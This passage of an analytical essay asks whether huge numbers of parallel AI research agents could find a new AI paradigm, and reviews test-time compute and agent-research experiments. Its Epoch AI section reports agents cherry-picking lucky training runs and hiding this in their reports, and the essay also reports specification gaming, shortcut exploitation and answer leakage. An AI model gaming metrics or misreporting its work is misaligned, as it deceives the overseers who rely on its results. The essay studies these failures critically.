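Gustafson thought people were misusing this formula. His laboratory had run three physics programs on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was serial, so the formula predicted speed-ups of roughly 110 to 200, but the laboratory measured speed-ups between 1,016 and 1,021. It had given the bigger machine bigger problems, such as more detailed simulations. The serial part stayed about the same size while the parallel part grew with the number of processors.

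Both arguments apply to a search for new paradigms. A million copies can pursue a million directions in the time one copy needs for one, so the search can grow with the number of copies, as Gustafson argued. But Amdahl's law still limits how much each direction can be sped up, because even the best one has to go through its own sequence of steps.

### How many researchers is a million copies worth?

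Economists often use a rougher measure, the duplication exponent λ (lambda). With L researchers, the pace of progress is proportional to

L^λ

If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed of progress. If λ is lower, each extra researcher adds less, for instance because people repeat one another's work.

| λ | What a million copies count as | Gain from doubling the number of copies |
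|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 15,800 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 41% |
| 0.3 | 63 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 16 | 15% |

The published estimates are too weak to show which of these rows is right. Economists' estimates for research in general average about 0.2, but they vary widely and show signs of publication bias. For AI research, Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast that thirty times as many researchers would make progress three times as fast, which implies a λ of about 0.3. Greenblatt's model uses 0.55. Both AI figures assume a fixed supply of chips, so they reflect a shortage of computing power as well as duplicated work.

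*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains why λ is hard to measure. If output per researcher falls as the workforce grows, researchers may be duplicating work or the remaining ideas may be harder to find, and the two effects are hard to separate. The exponent λ may also fall as the workforce grows, if researchers share out the easily divided tasks first.

Trammell's more basic objection, in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), is that any fixed λ above zero implies that a large enough workforce could finish any project in ten minutes. In Trammell's example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, build them and test them, probably several times over.

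Trammell therefore proposes that there is a ceiling on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the factory or software for coordinating agents, would raise the ceiling, but developing them is also research and takes time. How quickly the ceiling would rise has "barely been studied". Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and measuring their progress. In Sakana AI's experiment, a tiny version of this test, two agents were faster than one but four brought no further improvement.

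### Five findings in a row

Suppose a new paradigm depends on five findings, each of which builds on the one before. Each finding has 100 options, and only one is right. If researchers can test each choice separately, they need at most 100 × 5 = 500 trials. But if nothing works until all five findings are in place, they may have to try all 100^5, or ten billion, combinations.

With k findings and b options for each, the two numbers are b × k and b^k. In intermediate cases, a result appears only after two or three correct choices. The costs below use the earlier figure of $140 for a small test.

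| When a test shows progress | Trials needed at most | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| After every finding | 500 | $70,000 |
| After the second, fourth and fifth | 20,100 | $2.8 million |
| After the third and fifth | 1,010,000 | $141 million |
| Only after the fifth | 10 billion | $1.4 trillion |

The budget of 10^26 operations, worth about $140 million, is therefore just about enough if up to three findings in a row give no sign of progress. Allowing for a fourth would take 100 times as many trials.

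Whether a wide search can replace a long chain of steps depends more on how often the steps give feedback than on how many copies there are. A small test takes about three days on one chip. If the search needs five findings, each with 100 options, and every finding gives feedback, 100 copies can test all the options for one finding at once and finish the search in five rounds, or 15 days. A million copies would also need 15 days. Without feedback on each finding, the copies would have to test all 10 billion combinations, which would take a million copies with a chip each 10,000 rounds, or about 82 years.

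If researchers had good enough judgement to narrow the options for each finding from 100 to ten, even the search without feedback would take only 100,000 trials and cost $14 million. Narrowing the options this much would be as useful as having 100,000 times as many copies. The search would also be shorter if several combinations worked.

Some steps in past breakthroughs improved results on their own, as each of the last changes to diffusion models did for the pictures. Others would have helped little by themselves, such as the simpler hidden units introduced between the perceptron and AlexNet. Feedback can also mislead researchers when the right step makes the score worse at first, as work on open-ended search shows.

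### Which delays can fast copies shorten?

Amdahl's argument was about adding processors that were no faster than the first one. Automated researchers can think faster than people as well as outnumber them, which shortens some of the steps that have to happen in sequence.

Thinking is the easiest delay to shorten. Suppose each of the five findings takes a person 20 days of thinking and coding, followed by a three-day experiment. All five take 115 days in sequence. A copy that works 30 times as fast needs 16 hours of thinking and coding per finding, so it finishes all five in about 18 days, six times as fast as the person. But if each experiment takes 20 days, the same copy is less than twice as fast.

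Experiments are harder to shorten because training a network takes a long sequence of updates, each starting from the weights that the previous one produced. Extra chips can process more examples per update, but this shortens training only up to a point. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes other problems that are serial by nature, including the simulation of some physical systems.

A full-size training run takes about three months, according to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). If each of the five findings needed such a run, the runs alone would take 15 months, no matter how many copies the company had.

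Besides better scaffolding and other improvements to finished models, Forethought's study of automated AI research suggests three ways around long training runs:

- Companies could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a company could make each run three times as short and use the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.
- They could simply choose shorter runs. The present length is a compromise between speed and cost, and finishing early is worth more when models quickly go out of date.
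- They could move to a new paradigm that needs little or no training, perhaps one in which AI researchers design the system explicitly.

The last idea doesn't help a company that is still looking for a new paradigm. Shorter training runs seem more promising. If each of the five runs took half as long as the one before, they would take just under six months in total. But this works only if the efficiency gains carry over to the new approach.

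Forethought also estimated how much retraining would slow a software-only intelligence explosion. In its central case, AI software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining raises this to six, because the AI company uses one doubling to halve its training time. The acceleration therefore takes about 20% longer.

A simple simulation gave a longer delay than the 20% estimate. Without retraining, progress became infinitely fast after about five months, which is impossible but a convenient endpoint. With retraining, reaching that point took ten months if the first run lasted 30 days, and 16 months if it lasted 100 days. The 20% estimate assumes that companies gradually shorten their runs as AI takes over research, while the simulation starts with long runs and very fast progress. Both assume that companies can speed up training by spreading it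 over more chips. If they can't, the delay could be much longer.

The third source of delay is understanding, which grows as results come in. A failed experiment may show that researchers were asking the wrong question, and until then nobody knows that the next experiment is worth running. Even OpenAI's 88-hour Navier–Stokes search changed course after about fifty hours, when agents solved a related problem. Fast copies can interpret a result sooner, but they still have to wait for it. This delay is the hardest to predict, because nobody knows how many such surprises researchers will meet before they find a new paradigm.

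### Many short answers or one long one

Language models offer a small-scale test of breadth against depth, because a model can use extra computing power either to write many separate answers and choose one, or to keep working on a single answer.

In *Let Me Think!* (2025), Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues constructed a problem that strongly favours depth. The model gets a list of links between points and has to work out which of two targets connects to the starting point. The route passes through a series of junctions, each with a short path and a path twice as long, and the model can't tell in advance which is which.

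In a simplified mathematical version with many junctions, a run allowed slightly more than twice as many steps as the shortest route almost always succeeds, while one allowed slightly less than one and a half times as many does hardly better than a coin toss. The number of these shorter runs needed for a reliable majority vote grows exponentially with the number of junctions. This resembles the search for five findings without feedback, because a run that stops too early contributes almost nothing. Mirtaheri and colleagues saw a similar pattern in small transformers and in a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters.

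Results on ordinary tests are more mixed. *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) compared repeatedly refining an answer with taking a majority vote among separate answers, using five open models, three sets of reasoning problems and the same number of tokens for each method. Refining beat voting in 95.6% of comparisons and improved accuracy by up to 46.7%.

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, got a different result with newer models. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 60 competition problems in mathematics:

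| Method | Problems solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | 5.1 cents |
| Three answers, from which the model picks one | 52 | 17.6 cents |
| One answer, which the model criticises and may revise | 48 | 9.6 cents |

The last two methods had the same token limit, but revision used fewer tokens. The differences amount to only a few problems, and neither method helped Qwen3-Next, the only other model tested with both. On tasks that involved using apps, pausing regularly to review its own work reduced Flash's success rate from 49% to 34%.

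How a model chooses among its answers also matters. In Yang and colleagues' programming tests, the models submitted 376 correct programs out of 500 when they judged their own candidates, and 453 when the choice was based on running the same candidates on a few public examples. Most of the difference came from cases in which the judge failed to name a usable program.

Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models*, tested eight models with over thirty billion tokens and found no method that was always best. Problem difficulty may be part of the reason. According to *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling* (2026), separate answers work well on problems a model already solves fairly often, but beyond those, each additional problem often takes exponentially more computing power. Long shots are more like these harder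 problems. The best choice may also be a mixture, since *Parallel-Probe* (2026) reports that accuracy on a fixed budget depends heavily on how a model divides the budget between the number of attempts and their length.

### Branches that start from shared work

*Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) tested such a mixture on much longer projects. The 13 tasks included packing shapes into a rectangle, breaking codes, finding the source of groundwater pollution and building a very small image classifier. Some runs lasted more than four days.

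Agents working alone tended to settle on one approach and keep refining it. On one task, eight runs of the same agent ended with scores between 68 and 100, and more time did little to close the gap. The researchers' remedy works as follows:

1. Four agents start from nothing. Each uses about 6% of the budget, and the one with the best score becomes the leader.
2. The leader works alone until a third of the budget is gone.
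3. Four new agents each get a copy of the leader's files but not its conversation history. After another 6% each, the best one takes over as leader.
4. The leader continues alone, and the process repeats once more at two thirds of the budget.

The researchers compared this with one continued run and with the best of four separate runs. In the table, the worst run on a task scores 0 and the best scores 1.

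| Method | Share of the budget spent on the winning line of work | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| One continued run | 100% | 0.47 |
| Best of four separate runs | 25% | 0.54 |
| Fork-and-flush | About 46% | 0.78 |

Fork-and-flush had the best average on 12 of the 13 tasks. In another test on 11 of them, a single run scored 0.45, clearing the conversation without branching scored 0.55, branching without clearing scored 0.57, and doing both scored 0.71. The agents seem to have benefited from earlier work but been held back by the reasoning that produced it.

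On the packing task, three of the four branches in one round kept making small changes. The fourth switched to a very different design, and the run finished with a score of 93.9, compared with 84.6 for a typical single run. Cai and colleagues had told half of the branches in each round to try a different approach. Those branches won 46% of the rounds, about what would be expected by chance, so a fresh start seems to have helped more than the instruction did.

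The codebreaking task was the exception. One continued run solved an average of 155 of 200 puzzles, compared with 145 for fork-and-flush and 141 for the best of four. Perhaps this task had more serial depth than the others, but a single task is weak evidence.

Cai and colleagues gave the three methods equal budgets of language model tokens, but did not count the agents' own programs and training jobs, which took up most of the working time. In a search for new paradigms, those experiments could use most of the resources. Choosing one leader after a short trial also favours approaches that improve quickly, so a company looking for long shots should keep several.

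Branching also depends on the runs turning out differently. Cai and colleagues studied this with logic puzzles of adjustable difficulty and found that results varied most when a model did about half as well as a strong conventional program. When the puzzles were very easy or far too hard, all the runs did about the same. If a new paradigm is far beyond what the copies can do, more branches will mostly repeat the same failures, unless someone can divide the problem into smaller steps that give feedback.

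## How well do AI agents do at open-ended machine-learning research?

A wide search for the next AI paradigm depends on how good agents already are at machine-learning research. They are very good at improving their score on a fixed metric, but much worse at inventing a method or deciding what would answer a question.

### Improving a fixed score

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that sets an agent to work on the code for training a little language model. The agent changes the code, trains the model for five minutes, and keeps the change only if the model's error on unseen text has fallen. It can try about a hundred changes overnight. Karpathy left it working on his own training code for about two days, and it tried some 700 changes and found about 20 that helped. Those changes also helped a larger model, together cutting its training time by 11%.

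Such systems soon became common. *AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) counted 139 public code projects and 101 papers about AI research agents by 10 June. Autoresearch also became a standard for comparison, and was the single agent that Gao and colleagues' teams outpaced.

Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes a much larger test from August 2026, with 153 runs and 18 models. Each agent had eight GPUs, several days and no internet access. It had to train a language model with 124 million parameters to a set level of error in as few steps as possible. The starting code took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600.

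| Model | Steps in its best run | Share of the gap to the human record closed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 54% |
| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% |

Fable 5's best run was also the longest, at almost nine days. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 still led when Prime Intellect compared the models on equal time or equal numbers of experiments.

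Almost all the models found the same good ideas and differed mainly in how they tested them. Weaker models gave up on a whole family of ideas after one run, or treated their own crashes as proof that an idea was bad. Grok 4.5 lost one technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models went back to old failures after the rest of the code had changed. Fable 5 tested pairs of changes that made results worse separately but better together. Testing changes together can get a search past a step that gives no feedback by itself.

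None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and everything in the winning solutions resembled published work. Prime Intellect could not tell whether the models lacked originality or the task rewarded steady tuning.

Agents have beaten people at a similar race to train an image classifier on CIFAR-10. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports that Fable 5 improved on the record by 7.6%, while Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 failed to beat it. As its title suggests, some of the apparent gains came from exploiting the rules.

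### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, describe a 2026 experiment in which nine agents had to find new methods for a problem in AI alignment. People may one day have to train AI systems that are more capable than themselves. As a small-scale substitute, a weak model labels examples, making some mistakes, and a stronger model has to learn from those labels. The score is the "performance gap recovered":

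score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher is the weak model, the student is the stronger model trained on the teacher's labels, and the ceiling is the stronger model's accuracy when trained on correct labels. If the teacher's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the score is 0.75.

The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000.

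The comparison favors the agents, because the two people only tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and submit unlimited solutions for scoring. Even so, 0.97 is close to the maximum, and $18,000 is not much for that result.

The experiment also compared two ways of organising the agents. In one group, each of the nine started with a different research direction. In the other, they chose for themselves and soon crowded into a few approaches, such as training the model on its own predictions. The researchers sorted the ideas into eleven families and measured their variety with Shannon entropy:

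H = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is the share of agents working on a family. Nine agents in nine different families give 3.2 bits. If seven agents share one family and the other two each work on a different one, the figure falls to 1.0. Assigning directions kept the variety from collapsing, and the agents given directions improved faster and finished with a better score. This is good evidence that a manager can make up for copies being so alike, at least on a problem with a clear score.

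The agents also succeeded with several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. That supports wide search, because the experts were wrong about which directions were dead ends.

The methods only partly carried over to other settings. The best one also worked on mathematics and coding problems, while another worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production systems. It gained half a percentage point, which could easily be noise. They suspected they had adapted it badly, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tended to exploit peculiarities of the models and data the agents had worked with.

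Some of the agents' methods were shortcuts. On the mathematics problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On the coding problems, they worked out which solutions came from the same model and which models were usually right. The researchers had tried to remove such patterns beforehand, and used the chat task for the search because it was harder to cheat on.

### Epoch AI's test of invention

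In October 2026 Epoch AI reported a test of whether agents could invent a method as good as a recent human one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The human method was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a language model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had not seen the SDPO paper. Each got 3,000 GPU-hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

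On a generous count, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared equal training times and counted only the gain that came from the method itself, the figure fell to 15%. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models then made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs and kept the lucky ones, which Fable 5 described in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out. Both reports also made old ideas sound new. A company running a wide search would have to rerun every promising result before believing it.

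Epoch AI also tested GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO without attribution. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO but abandoned it after several bad experiments. Neither matched the original. Fable 5.1's failure is particularly discouraging for long shots because SDPO was already known to work. An agent testing an unknown idea would have even less reason to continue after bad results.

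One weakness of the test is that Epoch AI chose SDPO because it had succeeded. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably fail to invent anything as good, though nobody has measured the failure rate. If one agent in a hundred could invent something as good, two attempts would almost certainly both fail, but a company running thousands of copies could expect many successes.

### Two unpublished questions

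In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions with no score to improve. The questions came from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading conference, but were not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model trained on tables of data is given data unlike its training data.

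For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model usage, GPUs and full web access. The original authors then graded its paper as if reviewing it for the conference. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 (a rejection) and the other 1 out of 6 (a strong rejection).

The agents handled all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented GPUs that kept crashing. This surprised the researchers, since 9 of the 11 colleagues who answered a question about it in advance had expected the agents to get stuck on errors. The researchers also thought the agents' first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas.

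Then the agents rejected those hypotheses too quickly. Each began with its most ambitious idea, tested it carelessly on small or artificial data, and moved on to something more modest after a poor result, so it eliminated its best ideas first. Both agents had dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours. The one working on personas had planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on an approach after five. The other rejected six approaches in fourteen hours and then argued that no detector of the kind it wanted could exist.

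Kirgis and colleagues tried to prevent this by forbidding the agents to start writing for 48 hours. However, a subagent could lift the ban if it judged that the agents had explored enough, so the safeguard depended on the same judgement it was supposed to correct. AI reviewers didn't help much either. The agents' own reviewer never accepted a draft, but the agents responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

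One repeat of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test its leading hypothesis properly.

The study covered only two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers. Some of the core researchers are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close, as they acknowledge, but anyone can check the published reviews. The original authors had months to work and used far more GPU time, but the agents left part of their budgets unspent, so a shortage of resources is unlikely to explain their results. A more serious problem is that Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research, so Kirgis and colleagues could not test the company's strongest model. These limits may also have lowered Fable 5's result in Epoch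 AI's test, although the model still won Prime Intellect's race.

### The society of 936 agents

In a large population, one agent could pick up an idea that another had dropped too early. *A Society of AI Scientists*, which Rehaan Ahmad, Samuel Schmidgall and colleagues published in November 2026, is the broadest comparison of such a population with human researchers. According to Maier's summary, 35 human laboratories ran 936 agents over twelve weeks. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics and were supposed to leave the coding and writing to the agents. About two thirds of the agents used Claude models, and most of their experiments involved language models with at most 14 billion parameters.

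The agents shared a preprint server, created 229 chat rooms and wrote 936 studies. Their most popular subject was continual learning, which is about teaching a network new things without making it forget old ones. Ahmad and colleagues compared the agents' main studies on it with papers that leading conferences had accepted in 2025 and 2026:

| | 125 agent studies | 166 human papers |
|---|---|---|
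| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, measure or problem | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing one | 11% | 76% |

Most of the agents' studies diagnosed a problem in a test setup that the agents had built themselves, and did not propose a solution.

The table exaggerates the difference, because conferences prefer papers that introduce something new and beat existing methods. If they accepted a quarter of all submissions and none of the rejected papers introduced anything new, the share for all human submissions would be 0.9 × 0.25, or about 23%, close to the agents' 20%. Many rejected papers propose new methods, so acceptance decisions surely don't explain the whole gap. The agents also had less reason to invent things, since their community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones.

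Another comparison avoided this problem by matching 202 agent studies with human preprints from the same months, which don't need to be accepted by a conference. Two Gemini models rated the papers without seeing who had written them. The human papers scored only 0.39 points out of ten higher on novelty and 0.30 higher on significance, while the agents' papers scored about two points higher on experimental rigour. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) reported this combination of more rigour and fewer new concepts as the main finding. But AI ratings of novelty are questionable, because in another part of the study, 21 setups of text-only AI judges all failed a simple check with scrambled words.

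Agents were much better judges when they could examine or run the code. An agent editing a journal that the agents had founded read the code behind three submissions and found a serious flaw in each within 15 minutes. In one submission, the program had replaced failed attempts with the correct answers. After the editor's warning, another agent checked its own study, found that the answers had leaked into the test and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%. This kind of review could remove many false positives from a wide search with little effort.

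For long shots, the number of new ideas matters more than their share. Twenty percent of 125 is 25 studies with something new on one subject, and a population a thousand times larger might produce many more. However, the agents hardly built on one another's work. Their citation chains, in which one study cites another that cites an earlier one, were no deeper than random citations would have produced. A paradigm that needs five findings, each building on the last, would require much longer chains of real progress. The experiment may have been too short for such chains to form, since it began with one laboratory and most of the others joined only in the last of three stages.

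### Papers that passed peer review

Agents have had some success with peer review. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune 2026) describes The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments and writes papers. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of review at a workshop of a major conference. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, and according to Kirgis and colleagues the system's developers had submitted three. At that rate, about two of three typical submissions would be accepted. Another system, Zochi, did better by getting a paper into the main proceedings of a leading language-technology conference in 2025, but people helped prepare the manuscript and answer the reviewers.

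Passing peer review is also partly luck. The organisers of NeurIPS gave the same papers to two separate committees and found that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second attempt. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only those that are accepted.

ScientistTwo, a system from September 2026, took its research problems from published papers. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that AI reviewers judged its results and people scored a subset. Its reported wins therefore depend largely on AI judges that may share the agents' preferences and blind spots. Those wins, like DeepScientist's improvements to existing methods, were also on questions that human researchers had already found worth asking. A search for a neglected paradigm would have no such questions to start from.

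### Do newer models do better?

Newer models have surpassed nearly all the models in these tests, and progress on tasks with a fixed metric has been fast. In Prime Intellect's race, GPT-5.5 closed 8% of the gap to the human record and GPT-5.6 Sol closed 36%. Owen and Bye also think recent models do far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have.

The newest results on less structured work are still poor. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a November test of 25 machine-learning research problems. Agents had twelve hours and H100 chips for each problem, and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell short of the target. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two models and four others on real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.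 Neither test repeats the earlier ones, so it is hard to tell how much agents have improved at inventing methods. Kirgis and colleagues plan to run more questions with newer models, including Opus 5 and Fable 5.

The mathematical proofs of 2026 are a reason to expect agents to get better at machine-learning research. The agent that proved the Unique Games Conjecture had a very original idea, so a general lack of imagination probably isn't holding agents back in machine learning. They may do worse there because they have to decide whether to believe noisy results from training networks, whereas in mathematics they can use Lean to check whether a proof is right. If so, better experimental habits could help as much as more creative models.

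AI companies describe their own progress more favourably. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training after a fairly vague request. According to the same article, Anthropic said in June that people made only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of its research. But it also described Claude's part as the incremental work between major paradigm shifts.

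### Has any of this been a paradigm jump?

The agents made training faster, improved the use of imperfect labels and studied the behaviour of existing models, but all of these results stay within the current paradigm. The most radical proposal may be in doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026). The company had an agent examine a network during training and change the network's data, goal, learning rule or design. This automates decisions that people used to make before training started, but it still produces a neural network that learns from data.

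The agents' failure to find a new paradigm is only weak evidence against trying many long shots at once, because nobody had asked them to find one. Their tasks were to beat a score, match a known method or write an acceptable paper. The closest to a long shot was Lange and colleagues' work on training without backpropagation, and people had chosen that direction.

There have also been too few attempts. If all 936 studies in the society of agents had been long shots, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there would still have been a 91% chance that every one failed.

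A better test would use a method that started badly and later succeeded. Researchers could show agents an early, weak version of a technique too recent to be in their training data, hide it among dozens of ideas that failed, and see how many agents were still working on it after a month. Epoch AI's design already comes close to this. Fable 5.1 gave up on SDPO, which suggests that many agents would stop too soon.
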